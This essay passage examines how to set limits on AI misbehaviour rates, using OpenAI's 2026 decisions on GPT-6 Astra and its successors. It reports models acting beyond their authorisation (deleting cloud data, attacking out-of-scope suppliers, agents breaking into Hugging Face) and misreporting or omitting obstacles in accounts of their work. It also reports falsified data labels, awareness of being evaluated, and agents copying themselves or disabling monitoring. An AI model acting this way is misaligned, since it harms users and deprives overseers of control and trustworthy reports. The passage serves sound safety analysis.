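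Two and a half hours is quick enough if the agent only asks a chatbot a question, but it may not be if the agent copies itself elsewhere or disables the monitoring. Correction works as long as no error removes the ability to correct. Such an error should be grouped with the irreversible ones, for which the important measure is the chance that at least one occurs.

Another reply is that systems may learn the intended objective closely enough. Neural networks learn what a human face looks like without anyone listing its parts, and the human writing used to train a model includes a great deal about boredom. The model might then get every component slightly wrong instead of missing one entirely. Falling 1% short on all ten components still leaves about 90 points out of 100, even when the component scores are multiplied together.

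This would answer Yudkowsky if the errors stayed small for every option the system could reach, including those no person has seen. Good average accuracy on familiar cases doesn't establish that. A model may also understand what people want without having it as its objective. But nobody has shown that errors must be large for extreme options, and such errors matter less when a system has less power to reach those options.

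### How OpenAI decided in 2026

OpenAI's decisions during 2026 show how one leading developer handles the question. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework leaves them to judge how much risk reduction is sufficient.

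OpenAI sometimes publishes rates for everyday behaviour. It estimated that, even without further safeguards, 99.9534% of outputs from an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves 466 violations per million outputs. Harassment by a chatbot is mostly a low-stakes error in the sense above, so an average rate is a sensible way to measure it.

Deviation can do more harm when agents act on their own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long-running tasks whose failures existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face the same month, it also paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI later wrote that it had strengthened its alignment "thresholds" and set "higher bars" for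 the safety of training environments.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) justifies the release largely by comparing the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls alignment the main protection against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional one. The details are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged anything that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The system card also reports tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research that gave the model an opportunity to falsify data labels. UK AISI tested whether models would attack outside software suppliers during a simulated cybersecurity exercise, and Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety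 tests raise concerns* reports how often they did.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research) | 0.17% | 36% |
| Completed attacks on out-of-scope suppliers (UK AISI) | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Astra did much better than Sol in two of these tests and much worse in the third. Small changes to a test can also affect the results. In one UK AISI comparison, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. A limit on the rate of misbehavior therefore has to specify the test it applies to.

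The first row corresponds to about 630 serious flags per million tasks. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which would indicate a broader misaligned plan. But with 54,218 tasks, zero flags are compatible with a true rate of up to 55 per million, even if the monitor never misses anything. The models may also behave better in tests than in real use. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI warned in the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

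At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, and for telling users what work it had done. In some tests, it misreported its actions.

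Mint reports that the model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI did not let this improvement offset the unauthorised actions, which is consistent with the separate thresholds that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend. It kept the base model for future versions and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, planned further training that rewards the correct behaviour.

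The limits in these accounts are all based on something other than the distance between a learned and an intended objective. OpenAI cites rates of observed behaviour, comparisons with an earlier model, capability thresholds and expert judgement, none of which requires writing down U. But when each model is compared with the previous one, the baseline changes each time. OpenAI reported that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol on a test of computer use, which could mean a fall from 10% to 1.1% or from 0.1% to 0.011%.

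In November, OpenAI described its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家, the company is introducing safety cases that require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, even though this slows releases.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, which rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. OpenAI evidently considered this lapse small enough to accept, but outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the threshold without a number for it.
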